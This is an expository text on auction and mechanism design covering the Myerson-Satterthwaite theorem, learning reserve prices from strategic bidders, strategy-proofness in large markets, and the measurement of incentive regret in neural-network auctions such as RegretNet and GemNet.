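In the auctions so far, the seller set the rules and kept the money. A broker arranging a trade between a buyer and a seller has to learn both valuations. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the broker generally cannot make every worthwhile trade happen without putting in money.

Suppose the buyer's valuation v and the seller's valuation c are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Trade is efficient whenever v is above c. Under VCG, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so the broker loses v − c on every trade. The broker's expected loss is ⅙, which equals the expected gain from trade.

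Other payment rules do no better, because Myerson's formula fixes the average payments. A buyer with valuation v trades with probability v, so she must gain at least ∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2 on average, which comes to ⅙ over all valuations. By symmetry the seller must also gain at least ⅙. Trade creates only ⅙ of the ⅓ they need together, so the broker must supply at least the remaining ⅙. The argument requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility and that nobody expect to lose by taking part.

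If the broker may not lose money, some worthwhile trades must be given up. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best rule in this case allows trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. The buyer and the seller then each need an average gain of 9/128, and the remaining trades create exactly the 9/64 needed to cover both, about 84% of the gain under full efficiency.

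## Proofs: what happens when the seller reuses bids to set later prices

Suppose a seller has one print to sell today and another tomorrow. Ana values each at $10, and nobody else bids. The seller doesn't know what Ana would pay, so she sets no reserve today and will use today's bid as tomorrow's reserve. If Ana bids $10 today, she gets the first print for nothing and the second for $10, a total gain of $10. If she bids $1 today, she gets the first for nothing and the second for $1, a total gain of $19.

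Each auction is truthful on its own, because neither reserve depends on the bid in the same auction. Together they fail the menu test, because Ana's first bid changes what she pays for the two prints. Honest bids would give the seller the data needed to set a good reserve, but once Ana knows the seller will use them that way, she has a reason to lie.

### Data from bidders who will not return

The conflict disappears if each auction has new bidders. The seller can then treat honest bids from past auctions as a random sample of valuations, and only needs to know how large the sample must be to set later prices.

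*Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026) cites a result that a seller who charges the next buyer exactly what the last buyer bid earns at least half the optimal revenue on average, if the distribution of valuations is regular. To see why, let q be the chance that a buyer accepts a given price, and plot the revenue, price times q, against q. A price equal to a random valuation has a q that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its average revenue is the area under the curve. For a regular distribution the curve is concave, so that area contains a triangle with base 1 and the height of the curve's peak, and is therefore at least half the peak. With valuations uniform between 0 and 1, the seller earns 1/6 on average, compared with 1/4 from the best price.

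Getting close to the optimum takes more data. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many sampled valuations m a seller needs for each bidder to earn a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue from new valuations, when bidders' distributions may differ. Without any assumption about the distributions, no number is enough. Suppose a buyer's valuation is M² with probability 1/M and zero otherwise. The best price, M², earns M on average, but if M is far larger than the number of samples, the seller probably sees only zeros and has to guess M.

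Under standard assumptions that rule out such extreme cases, Cole and Roughgarden proved that the required number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of bidders. The dependence on the number of bidders surprised them, because one sample per bidder is enough for a quarter of the optimal revenue. The number of bidders matters when bidders differ and the seller wants nearly all of the optimal revenue. In their hard cases, most of the revenue comes from bids higher than any sampled valuation. The seller cannot tell whether such a bid is at the top of the bidder's range, where her virtual value equals the bid, or in the middle of a longer range, where her virtual value is much lower.

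Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, found the exact rates, up to logarithmic factors, for n bidders competing for one item:

| Assumption about the valuations | Samples needed per bidder |
|---|---|
| Regular | n/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | n/ε² |
| Between 1 and H | nH/ε² |
| Between 0 and 1, with ε the absolute loss | n/ε² |

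The monotone hazard rate condition is stricter than regularity and excludes long tails of very high valuations. With five bidders and a tolerated loss of 5%, the bounds are 40,000 samples per bidder for regular distributions and 2,000 under the stricter condition, ignoring constants and logarithms. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) still describes these bounds as optimal.

Guo and colleagues' method keeps rare high values in the sample from pushing the price too high. Suppose 99 of 100 sampled valuations are $10 and one is $2,000. In the sample, a price of $2,000 earns $20 per buyer, twice as much as a price of $10. But if only one buyer in 1,000 would really pay $2,000, that price earns $2 per buyer. The method lowers q, the estimated chance of a sale at each price, by roughly its sampling error, √(q(1 − q)/m), where m is the number of samples. It then runs Myerson's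 optimal auction on the lowered estimates. At $2,000, both the estimate and its error are about 1%, so the lowered estimate is close to zero and the seller chooses $10. Underestimating is safe because an auction designed for lower valuations earns at least the predicted revenue when valuations turn out to be higher.

Even if buyers respond truthfully, a seller's records may not show which price is best. Suppose a seller has always charged $60 and half of her buyers accepted. If the others would have paid $59, she should lower the price, but if they would have paid only $10, she should not. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies records in which past reserves have hidden the low bids. In one of its examples, the best reserve could be 0.5 or about 0.72, depending on the hidden bids. The paper recommends the reserve at which the largest possible loss from pricing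 too high equals the largest possible loss from pricing too low. Whenever the data don't determine the best reserve, keeping the old one has a larger worst-case loss than switching to the recommended one.

### Patient buyers who return

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in each of T rounds. This can happen on an ad exchange, where many auctions attract only one bidder. The seller announces her pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer acts to maximize her own total gain over all the rounds.

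Standard learning algorithms do badly here. If the buyer refuses every price above a few cents, higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles on a few cents. This counts as success by the usual measure, because no fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepts every price below her valuation. They call the difference strategic regret.

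If valuations lie between 0 and 1 and the buyer cares about later rounds as much as the current one, every pricing algorithm provably has a strategic regret of at least T/12 over T rounds for some buyer. The seller's worst-case average loss per round is therefore at least 1/12, however many rounds there are to learn from.

The proof turns the T rounds into a single sale, much as in the revelation principle. The buyer reports a valuation v. The seller simulates how a buyer with that valuation would play all the rounds, picks one round at random and trades on its terms. Honest reporting is best because the simulated strategy is already optimal for v. A seller who learns therefore earns no more per round than some truthful one-off sale would. If v is uniform between 0 and 1, such a sale earns at most ¼ on average, while v averages ½. The average loss is at least ¼, so for some valuation the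 seller loses at least ¼ per round, which exceeds the theorem's figure.

The seller can still learn the valuation. If she posts random prices that ignore the buyer's past answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and his answers soon reveal what he would pay. But the seller cannot profit from this knowledge, because the buyer will change his answers if she plans to use them. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls this result the No Learning Theorem. It also shows that learning can be beneficial outside the classic pricing problem, even against a buyer as patient as the seller.

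### How far bidders can push a reserve down

When bidders differ, a seller can give each one a personal reserve based on that bidder's past bids. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) distinguishes two versions. With lazy reserves, only the highest bidder can win, and the item stays unsold if her bid is below her reserve. With eager reserves, the seller first discards every bid below its reserve and then runs a second-price auction among the rest.

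In *Thresholding at the monopoly price*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) worked out how a bidder can exploit lazy reserves. If her valuations are uniform between 0 and 1 and she bids honestly, the seller sets her reserve at ½. The exploit is to bid honestly only when her valuation v is above ½ and to bid 0.25/(1 − v) when it is lower, so her lowest bid is ¼.

A seller who treats these bids as valuations computes what each reserve would earn from the bidder. For r between ¼ and ½, the bidder now bids at least r with probability 0.25/r, so every reserve in that range appears to earn ¼. If the bidder raises her low bids very slightly, the lowest of these reserves appears to earn the most, and the seller cuts the reserve from ½ to ¼.

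The bidder loses money on some lots. When she values one at 0.2, she bids about 0.31 and pays at least 0.25 if she wins. But she also wins lots that she values between ¼ and ½, which the old reserve kept unsold. Against one honest rival with the same distribution, her average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.132, which Nedelec and colleagues give as a 57% increase. The seller's revenue stays the same. A bidder who also knows the distribution of her rival's bids can gain 76% by bidding honestly only when she values a lot above about 0.8. With log-normal valuations, a common model for advertising, the strategy that needs no knowledge of rivals gains 29.5%. These figures assume that the seller takes bids at face value and that only one bidder exploits this.

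*Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues, 2018) analyses a Myerson auction that the seller tunes to past bids. With n bidders whose valuations are uniform, a bidder who shades every bid by a small fraction gains about 1/(2n) times that fraction. The paper concludes that the incentive fades as the number of bidders grows, but a bidder's profit shrinks faster than 1/n, so the gain grows relative to profit. By the paper's payoff formula, shading every bid by 1% raises profit by about 2% with two bidders and about 5% with ten.

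If all the bidders respond this way, the seller gains nothing from optimising her prices. Abeille and colleagues found an equilibrium among identical bidders with the same outcome as a second-price auction without a reserve. Two bidders with valuations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would then pay the seller a total of ⅓ on average, compared with 5/12 if they bid honestly and she set the optimal reserve.

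A seller can exploit bidders who use learning software by adapting her rules to it. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, a 2026 paper, presents bidding algorithms that limit how much a seller who changes the auction between rounds can earn from bidders who use them.

### Pricing each bidder from other people's bids

The most direct remedy is to ignore a bidder's own bids when setting her price. This makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy within a single auction. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues applied the idea to goods that a seller can copy freely, such as films. The seller starts out knowing nothing about the distribution of valuations, so she has to learn it from the same bidders she is selling to.

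A seller can offer each bidder the price that would earn the most from all the others. This works well on average when there are many bids drawn independently from one distribution, but it can fail badly on other inputs. Suppose 10 bidders value a film at $10 and 90 value it at $1. Selling to the ten at $10 or to everyone at $1 would earn $100. For a $10 bidder, the others include nine at $10, so a price of $10 would earn $90 from them and a price of $1 would earn $99. The seller therefore offers her the film for $1. For a $1 bidder, the others include all ten at $10, so a price of $10 would earn $100 and a price of $1 would earn $99. The seller offers him the film for $10, and he refuses. The seller makes only ten sales at $1 each, earning $10.

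Goldberg and colleagues proved that every deterministic truthful auction that treats bidders alike has such bad cases. Their solution is to divide the bidders into two groups at random, compute the best price for each group, and offer that price to the other group. Suppose each group has 50 bidders, with six bidding $10 in the first group, four bidding $10 in the second, and everyone else bidding $1. The best price is $10 for the first group and $1 for the second. Swapping the prices earns $50 from the first group and $40 from the second.

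Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan proved that this random-sampling auction earns on average at least a quarter of the optimal single-price revenue when at least six bids reach the optimal price, and at least 1/4.68 of it otherwise. The earlier bound was 1/15. The optimal price is chosen only from prices at which at least two bidders buy, because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of the revenue from a single enormous bid.

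Setting each bidder's price from other people's bids protects truthful bidding less completely when auctions repeat. If Ana's earlier bids raise Ben's reserve, she may profit by using them to exclude him from a later auction. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example in which three bidders bid 7, 5 and 3 and face reserves of 2, 6 and 1. With eager reserves, the seller discards the second bid because it is below its reserve, and the first bidder pays 3. With lazy reserves, the second bid still sets the price and the first bidder pays 5, so she gains nothing by raising a rival's reserve.

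The seller must also be able to learn about Ana's valuations from other bidders' bids. Nedelec and colleagues point out that the method cannot handle a dominant buyer, whose valuations are higher than everyone else's. It works best when bidders are alike, but then competition already keeps prices up, so the seller has less need of a reserve.

### Limiting the influence of one bid

A seller can also use everyone's bids while limiting how much any single bid affects later prices. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, first consider a seller who faces one bidder a day and charges the price that would have earned the most from all previous bids. Suppose today's price is 0.5. A bidder with a valuation of 0.4 will lose anyway, so he can bid zero. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 can bid exactly 0.5 and still win. Both bids can bring down later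 prices, which may fall to nearly zero.

Lying is free in this example, and its effect on later prices can be large. Huang and colleagues change both:

- On a small random fraction α of days, the seller posts a random price. This price may fall between a false bid and the true valuation, so a bid more than 2α away from the valuation costs the bidder at least α³/2 on average.
- On other days, the seller picks the price with the best revenue record after adding random noise to the records. The noise ensures that changing one bid changes the probability of any later outcome by at most a factor of about 1 + ε, apart from a negligible remainder.

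Computer scientists call the second property differential privacy and developed it to protect people whose data go into published statistics. If a bidder takes part at most τ times, a lie today can raise her later gains by at most about 2ετ. When the seller adds enough noise to keep this bound below α³/2, a bidder loses more from a large lie than she can gain, so every bid stays within 2α of the bidder's valuation. Bids this accurate are good enough for learning, because a price 2α below the best one still sells to everyone who would have bought at the best one. The seller therefore loses at most 2α per round from the inaccuracy.

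The usual privacy guarantee covers a change to one bid while all the others stay fixed, but a bidder who lies today will also bid differently tomorrow because she sees different prices. Huang and colleagues therefore protect the noisy records themselves. Today's bid then affects later events, including her own later bids, only through those records, provided that bidders cannot see the results of rounds they didn't take part in.

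The method needs one of two conditions:

- No bidder appears in a constant share of the rounds, so τ becomes negligible compared with T.
- Bidders are impatient, meaning that they discount each later round by a factor γ that is not too close to 1.

If neither holds, the seller may face the same patient buyer every day, and the linear loss that Amin and colleagues proved applies. Under the first condition, the seller loses at most about αT in total once T reaches roughly τ/α⁴. For α = 0.05 (a loss of 5% of the highest possible price per round) and bidders who appear up to ten times, that is 1.6 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. That many auctions is feasible for an ad exchange but not for an art dealer.

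Earlier work instead used privacy to guarantee that a bidder gains almost nothing by lying. The bidder may still submit a wildly false bid, which would ruin the seller's data. Random prices prevent this by making large lies costly.

When each round has several bidders and several copies of the item, Huang and colleagues also hide each bid's effect on the other bidders' results, and they compare the seller's revenue only with what the best single reserve price for all bidders would earn. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) extends the approach to prices that depend on features of the item or the user. The seller privately selects which bids to learn from and occasionally posts a random price. The paper also proves that the learning problem is computationally hard in general, even when every buyer is honest.

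### Impatient bidders

Discounting helps the seller only if lying costs the bidder something today. In the opening example, Ana lost nothing today by lying, so she would lie even if she cared very little about tomorrow.

Now suppose Ana values each print at $10 and the seller offers one every day for $6. If she refuses once, she gives up a $4 gain today, and the seller lowers the price permanently. If she values each day's gain at 99% of the previous day's, the same gain on every later day is worth 99 times that gain today. She therefore refuses if the price cut is $1, which is worth $99 to her, but buys if it is 4 cents, which is worth only $3.96.

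Amin and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle. It starts at the highest possible price, lowers the price by a small percentage after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. They measure the buyer's patience by her horizon, the sum of her discount factors over all T rounds. If her valuation is fixed, the seller's total loss is at most proportional to the horizon times √T, so the average loss per round approaches zero if the horizon grows more slowly than √T.

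When the buyer's valuation changes from round to round, the seller alternates between testing several prices and charging the best one found. The test phases are longer than accurate measurement requires, so a buyer who wants to mislead the seller must first give up many good purchases.

*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) covers several returning bidders who each have a fixed valuation. In each round, the algorithm sets prohibitive reserves for all but one bidder, who then faces a take-it-or-leave-it price and no rivals. After enough rounds, it drops the bidders who cannot have the highest valuation. If all the bidders discount the future, the seller's total loss over T rounds grows only as log log T, and log log T is below 5 when T is a million. The constant factor depends on how heavily the bidders discount.

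*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who can offer an impatient buyer a menu in each round. Its upper bound on the loss requires a constant discount rate, while its lower bound holds for any discount factors that never rise.

All of these models assume that the seller has unlimited patience, announces her algorithm and sticks to it. The assumption that buyers are less patient is plausible for an advertiser promoting a film's release, who has little use for ads a month later. Nedelec and colleagues doubt that it holds in online advertising generally.

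### Strategy-proofness in the large

A more general reason to expect honesty is that one person among thousands can hardly move a price. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) turns this idea into a definition. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if honest reporting becomes a best choice as the number of participants grows without limit, when the others' reports are drawn independently from any distribution in which every report is possible. This is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness but stronger than Bayesian incentive compatibility, which covers only one distribution.

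In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid. Suppose two prints are for sale. Ana values each at $100, and Ben and Cleo bid $80 and $50 for one print each. If Ana bids honestly for both, she pays $80 each and gains $40. If she bids for only one, Ben gets the other, the price falls to $50, and she gains $50. With thousands of prints and bidders, giving up a print would normally lower the price by only a cent or so, so Ana would lose the profit on that print and save almost nothing on the others. The uniform-price auction is therefore strategy-proof in the large.

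A large market doesn't make truthful bidding optimal in a pay-as-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids. If Ana values the item at $100 and expects bids above about $80 to win, she should bid $81, even though she cannot influence the $80 threshold.

Azevedo and Budish classified a range of mechanisms this way and found that those with documented misreporting in real markets, including pay-as-bid auctions, all fail the test. In 2013 the Wharton School adopted a course-allocation system that passes it. Students spend a budget of artificial money on courses, and Wharton advised them to report their true preferences because each was "only one of 1600 students" and could not influence the prices.

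The revelation principle also extends to large markets in which the seller does not know the distribution of valuations. In the halving auction, she needed that distribution to shade bids correctly. In a large market, she can estimate it from the reports and then play the corresponding equilibrium strategy for each participant. One report barely changes the estimate, so nobody gains much by misreporting. The construction requires the original equilibria to vary smoothly with the distribution.

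The definition leaves out some kinds of strategic behaviour. It assumes private values and that everyone, or everyone within a few large groups, is treated alike, and it doesn't specify how many participants are enough. Even in a huge market, one bidder can sometimes change the price for everyone. If the highest losing bid is $80 and the next is $20, a bidder who withdraws one of her winning bids cuts the price to $20. Azevedo and Budish accept this because such coincidences are rare when the other reports are random.

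When a seller uses past bids to set reserves, market size matters only if she pools the data. A single bid hardly affects a reserve computed from a million people's bids. But if she computes a personal reserve for Ana from Ana's bids alone, Ana controls all the data used to set it, however many other bidders there are.

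## Computational tests: searching an auction rule for profitable lies

In the GSP example, an advertiser who values a click at $10 gains $1.20 per search by bidding honestly and $1.44 by bidding $3. The difference of $0.24 is her incentive regret, the most she could gain by misreporting instead of telling the truth. Arithmetic is enough here because she can reach only four outcomes, the three slots or none. For rules that are secret or too complicated to analyse, researchers search for the best lie by computer. They fix the other bids r, run the auction on the bidder's true valuation v, run it again on many false reports b, and record the largest gain:

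regret = max over b of [v·x(b, r) − p(b, r)] − [v·x(v, r) − p(v, r)].

They usually repeat this for thousands of randomly drawn sets of valuations and report the average.

If the search finds a profitable lie, the auction is not truthful, but a search that finds none may have missed one. In the GSP example, a search of only the bids between $5 and $20 would have found no regret, because all those bids win the top slot at the same price. The largest gain a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the true regret, and how close it comes depends on how thorough the search was.

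Even when average regret is calculated exactly, it can be low while a few bidders have much to gain by lying. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that bids are close to valuations, because it measures how much bidders could gain by lying, not whether they lie. In a second-price auction where the highest rival bid is $90, for example, Ben loses nothing by bidding $10 for a painting he values at $80.

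### Measuring regret in live advertising systems

An advertiser cannot see the code of the auctions she enters, only whether she won and what she paid. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) shows how to estimate regret from this information alone.

They had two reasons to doubt that advertising systems are truthful even when the individual auctions are. One is that auctions often run in a chain. Suppose a platform holds a second-price auction among its clients and enters the winner's bid in a publisher's second-price auction. The winning client pays the platform the second-highest client bid, and the platform pays the publisher. The other client bids $6 and an outside advertiser bids $7. A client who values the ad at $6.50 wins the platform's auction with an honest bid but loses the publisher's. If she bids $8, she wins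 both and pays $6, a gain of $0.50. Her threshold price is $7 because she has to beat both rivals, but the platform charges her only the other client's $6 bid.

The other reason is that some publishers set the reserve as a share of the highest bid. If the reserve is half the highest bid and the only rival bids $3, an advertiser who values the ad at $10 pays $5 if she bids honestly. Any bid between $3 and $6 wins at $3, so her regret is $2. In a first-price auction against the same rival, she gains nothing by bidding honestly and almost $7 by bidding just above $3, so her regret is almost $7. Neither auction is truthful, but the first-price auction gives her a much stronger reason to lie.

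To measure regret, Feng and colleagues have a test bidder enter many auctions and divide them at random into blocks. She bids her valuation in one block and a different false bid in each of the others. She then computes her average gain in each block from how often she won and what she paid on average.

She can't test every possible bid many times, so an algorithm chooses which ones to try. For each bid, it adds a margin for uncertainty to the average gain so far, and the margin shrinks as data on that bid accumulate. It then tests the bids with the highest totals, so promising and rarely tried bids get more tests and the bidder wastes little money on clearly poor ones.

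A platform wants to know the worst regret an advertiser could have at any valuation. It can estimate this from the same test data, because the win rate and price at a given bid don't depend on the bidder's valuation. Tests at $5 show what an advertiser with a valuation of $5 would get by bidding honestly, and also what one with a valuation of $8 would get by claiming $5.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on simulated GSP auctions with five slots, 20 rivals and 1,000 possible bids. With 1,024 auctions per step and a known valuation, dividing the auctions into eight blocks worked best. Four blocks worked best for finding the worst valuation. With many more blocks, each contained too few auctions to give a reliable average.

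The method assumes that conditions stay the same and that a bid affects only its own auction, so it would miss Ana's lie in the two-print example, which pays off only through the next day's reserve. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experimental design by Lahaie and colleagues that covers this case. The method also averages over competing bids before picking the best lie, so it passes auctions that are only Bayesian incentive compatible, such as the halving auction.

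### Envy as a substitute

The operator of an auction knows all the bids and can compute regret for each auction, but doing so means rerunning the auction with many alternative bids for every bidder. In *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss*, Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues (2019) propose a measure that needs only one run: a bidder's envy, which is the most she would gain by swapping her slot and payment for another bidder's.

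In the GSP example, the $10 advertiser would gain $0.24 by swapping places with the occupant of the second slot, so her envy equals her regret. They are equal because she can take the second slot by lowering her bid, and she would then pay what its present occupant pays. An advertiser who moves up would pay more than the slot's present occupant does, because the occupant she displaces would become the next bidder down and set a higher price.

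Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that in VCG and GSP auctions for ranked slots, envy is at least as large as regret, and the two are equal when all bids differ. Low envy therefore guarantees low regret in these auctions, but not in a first-price auction. If two bidders value an item at $10 and $8 and bid honestly, the winner pays $10 and doesn't envy the loser, who gets nothing. But she could have won by bidding just over $8, so her regret is nearly $2.

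Envy can also raise a false alarm, appearing where no lie is profitable. Suppose two bidders each truthfully bid $3 and face personal reserves of $1 and $5. The first wins and pays $1. The second would gain $2 if she could win at that price, but no bid can get her the item for less than $5. For an operator who wants to guarantee truthfulness, such a false alarm is less harmful than a missed lie.

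For rules outside the theorem, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues trained statistical models to predict regret. Models that used envy explained 78% to 86% of the variation in regret, while models that used prices and values explained 47% to 77%. These predictions can flag suspicious auctions, but they guarantee nothing. The researchers also show that the welfare lost through misreporting is at most four times the total envy when the auction achieves no more than an eighth of the best possible welfare, a condition that excludes any auction that works tolerably well.

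### Auctions designed by neural networks

Nobody knows, in general, which truthful auction of several different items raises the most revenue, even with two items and two bidders. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers, to act as the allocation and payment rules. Paul Dütting, David Parkes and colleagues started this approach in 2019 with RegretNet.

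Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025), in *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, describe how it works. One network turns the bids into each bidder's probability of winning each item, with a dummy bidder who receives whatever the seller keeps. Another network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and she pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she receives. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her valuation. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

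revenue − Σ λ·regret − (ρ/2)·Σ regret²,

where the sums run over the bidders and λ and ρ set the size of the penalty. At each step, a search looks for each bidder's best lie against the current networks, and the training program then changes the networks to improve the score. It raises λ as long as regret remains, so lies become steadily more expensive.

The score depends on how well the search finds profitable lies. Suppose there is one buyer whose valuation is uniform between 0 and 1, λ is 1, and the squared term is ignored. A fixed price of ½ earns ¼ on average and has no regret, so it scores 0.25. Charging the buyer whatever she reports would earn ½ on average from honest reports, but she could report zero and keep her whole valuation, so regret also averages ½ and the score is 0. If the search found only a fifth of that regret, the score would be 0.4, and training would select this rule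 over the fixed price, although it earns nothing from a buyer who knows to report zero.

Several later networks make the same trade-off. ALGnet recasts training as a game between the auctioneer and a misreporter, RegretFormer uses the attention layers common in language models, and CITransNet also takes in public information about bidders and items. Pham and colleagues extend the method to bidders who value bundles of items. With ten items, each bidder has 1,023 possible bundles to value. These auctions are also only approximately truthful.

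### The January 2026 re-test

Finding the best lie is hard with many items because a bidder can misreport each valuation separately. If valuations lie between 0 and 1 and the search tries steps of 0.001, a bidder valuing ten items has about 10³⁰ possible reports. The usual search starts from random reports and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that raises the bidder's gain fastest. It can stop too early or get stuck at a report that is better than nearby reports but worse than a distant one.

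You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, found that researchers had used very different searches. RegretNet's used 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps. ALGnet's used 300 of each, with a learning rate (which scales the size of the steps) one hundredth of RegretNet's. RegretFormer's used one start and 1,000 steps. You and colleagues applied all three searches to all three auctions, with three bidders and ten items:

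| Auction | Regret found by RegretNet's search | By ALGnet's search | By RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

The regret found in RegretFormer rose from 0.00517 to 0.144, a factor of 28, when You and colleagues switched to ALGnet's search settings. But the same settings found the least regret in the other two auctions. No single search found the most regret in every auction, so an auction that passes one search may still fail another.

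For ALGnet, the number of steps mattered most. With 300 starts, the measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00463 after 1,000 and 0.00467 after 2,000. The last figure is three times the regret at ALGnet's own setting of 300 steps. With five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, but reaching an estimate that had stopped rising took 216.9 hours and gave 0.00524.

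#### A lower bound, one item at a time

A quick check from You and colleagues tries every value for a bidder's report on item 1 while keeping her other reports honest, then does the same for each other item. With ten items this takes 10,000 trials per bidder instead of 10³⁰. The largest gain found is a lower bound on her regret, because lies about one item are among the lies she could tell.

For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound was 0.00217 and took about five minutes to compute. ALGnet's own search had given only 0.00156, so it must have missed a more profitable lie.

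The bound can be far too low when the best lie involves several items. Suppose a bidder wins two prints and pays $16 for them unless she understates her valuation of both, in which case she still wins them and pays $10. Changing one report at a time reveals no gain, although her regret is $6. You and colleagues use the sum of the gains for the separate items as a rough estimate, which is also zero here. They acknowledge that this sum can be well below the true regret when an auction seriously violates truthfulness.

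Their final method starts the usual search once from all the one-item lies combined and once from each alone. For RegretFormer they added 240 more starts, using random reports and random variations on the honest report and on the combined lie. In the case that had taken 216.9 hours, the guided search found 0.00525 in 1.19 hours. In auctions with two items, which are small enough to check every report on the grid, it came within 0.00001 of the exact answer.

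With three bidders and ten items, the guided search gave these results:

| Auction | Regret by its own search | Regret by the guided search | Revenue if bids are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original figure held up here, and with five bidders it rose only from 0.00472 to 0.00525. CITransNet's estimated regret rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in a test with three bidders and ten items. The new figures are still lower bounds, but they agree with exhaustive search in small auctions, which suggests that most of them are close to the true regret.

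#### What this does to revenue

RegretFormer appears to earn 12% more revenue than RegretNet, but the comparison assumes honest bids in both auctions. The extra revenue is 0.64, or about 0.21 per bidder, while a RegretFormer bidder could gain about 0.37 on average by lying. Bidders who found those lies would use them, so the revenue figure would no longer be accurate.

The correct figure could be higher or lower than 5.54. To find it, a designer would have to work out how all three bidders would shade their reports in response to one another, a calculation that truthful bidding was supposed to make unnecessary. Ranking auctions by revenue on honest reports therefore favours rules whose violations the search failed to find. Any optimiser that uses such a search as its constraint has the same bias, because it tends to settle on rules with profitable lies that the search misses.

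### Looking inside a trained auction

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of a trained network create the incentive to lie. They studied a CITransNet auction for two bidders and five items. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or features, from a set of 512. Replacing the original numbers with the rewritten ones changed the auction's allocations and payments very little.

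Kong and colleagues then multiplied each feature in turn by 0, ½, 1 and 2. For 165 features, a stated quantity such as revenue, welfare or a bidder's gain moved steadily in the direction they had specified beforehand. They repeated the search for lies at each setting. Strengthening 26 of the 165 features significantly raised regret, and strengthening 17 significantly lowered it. Doubling one feature that increases a bidder's gain raised average regret by 0.033.

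The increases are more convincing than the decreases. A larger measured regret means the search found profitable lies, while a smaller one may mean only that such lies became harder to find. Kong and colleagues used 20 starts and 200 steps, repeated three times. You and colleagues had already found that CITransNet's standard search, with 100 starts and 200 steps, understates the network's regret. A stronger search on the 17 features would show whether the incentive to lie can be weakened this way.

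### Auctions that need no search

A designer can build the auction so that no profitable lie exists. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) does this by building the menu test into the auction. Its network uses only the other bidders' bids to produce each bidder's price list, and the bidder gets the option on it that is best according to her own report.

Two bidders may choose the same item. Scaling down their shares to resolve the clash would bring back the incentive to lie, because Ana's report affects Ben's choice, which would then affect her share. Wang and colleagues penalise such clashes during training, then remove the remaining ones by changing prices.

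Suppose Ana's best option is item A. Ben values A at $2 and B at $6, and his list offers both for $5 or B alone for $4. He would choose both, gaining $3, but then he and Ana would both be assigned A. If the price of the pair rises above $6, he chooses B alone, gaining $2. An optimisation program finds small price changes like this for a grid of possible bids. To cover bids between the grid points, it makes the option that avoids a conflict better than the conflicting ones by a safety margin, based on how fast the network's prices can change as bids change. A solution always exists, since the program can make every option so expensive that a bidder prefers to buy nothing.

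GemNet is exactly truthful for bidders who want one item or who value a set at the sum of its items' values. In tests with up to eight bidders and ten items, it earned more than the best weighted versions of VCG that neural networks had found, and slightly less than RegretNet. The gap with RegretNet overstates the revenue lost to exact truthfulness, because RegretNet's revenue was calculated assuming honest bids, even though its bidders can gain a little by lying.

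#### Proving that a network is truthful

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, October 2026) replaces the search for lies with a proof. It considers the sale of one item to bidders whose valuations are correlated. Giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value can then fail to be truthful, because Ana's bid also changes what the seller should expect from Ben. If she raises her bid, his virtual value may rise above hers, and she loses. With three or more bidders and no lotteries, even approximating the best truthful auction is NP-hard.

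One approach is to train a very small network to imitate the virtual-value rule, using a variant of the virtual value that is never negative. The network is too small to copy the rule's fine detail, where most monotonicity violations occur. A solver then looks for any remaining violation, meaning a bid that wins and a higher bid by the same bidder that loses while the other bids stay fixed. Because the network is made of straight-line pieces, the solver can check every possible bid instead of a sample. If it finds no violation, this proves that the auction is truthful with threshold prices.

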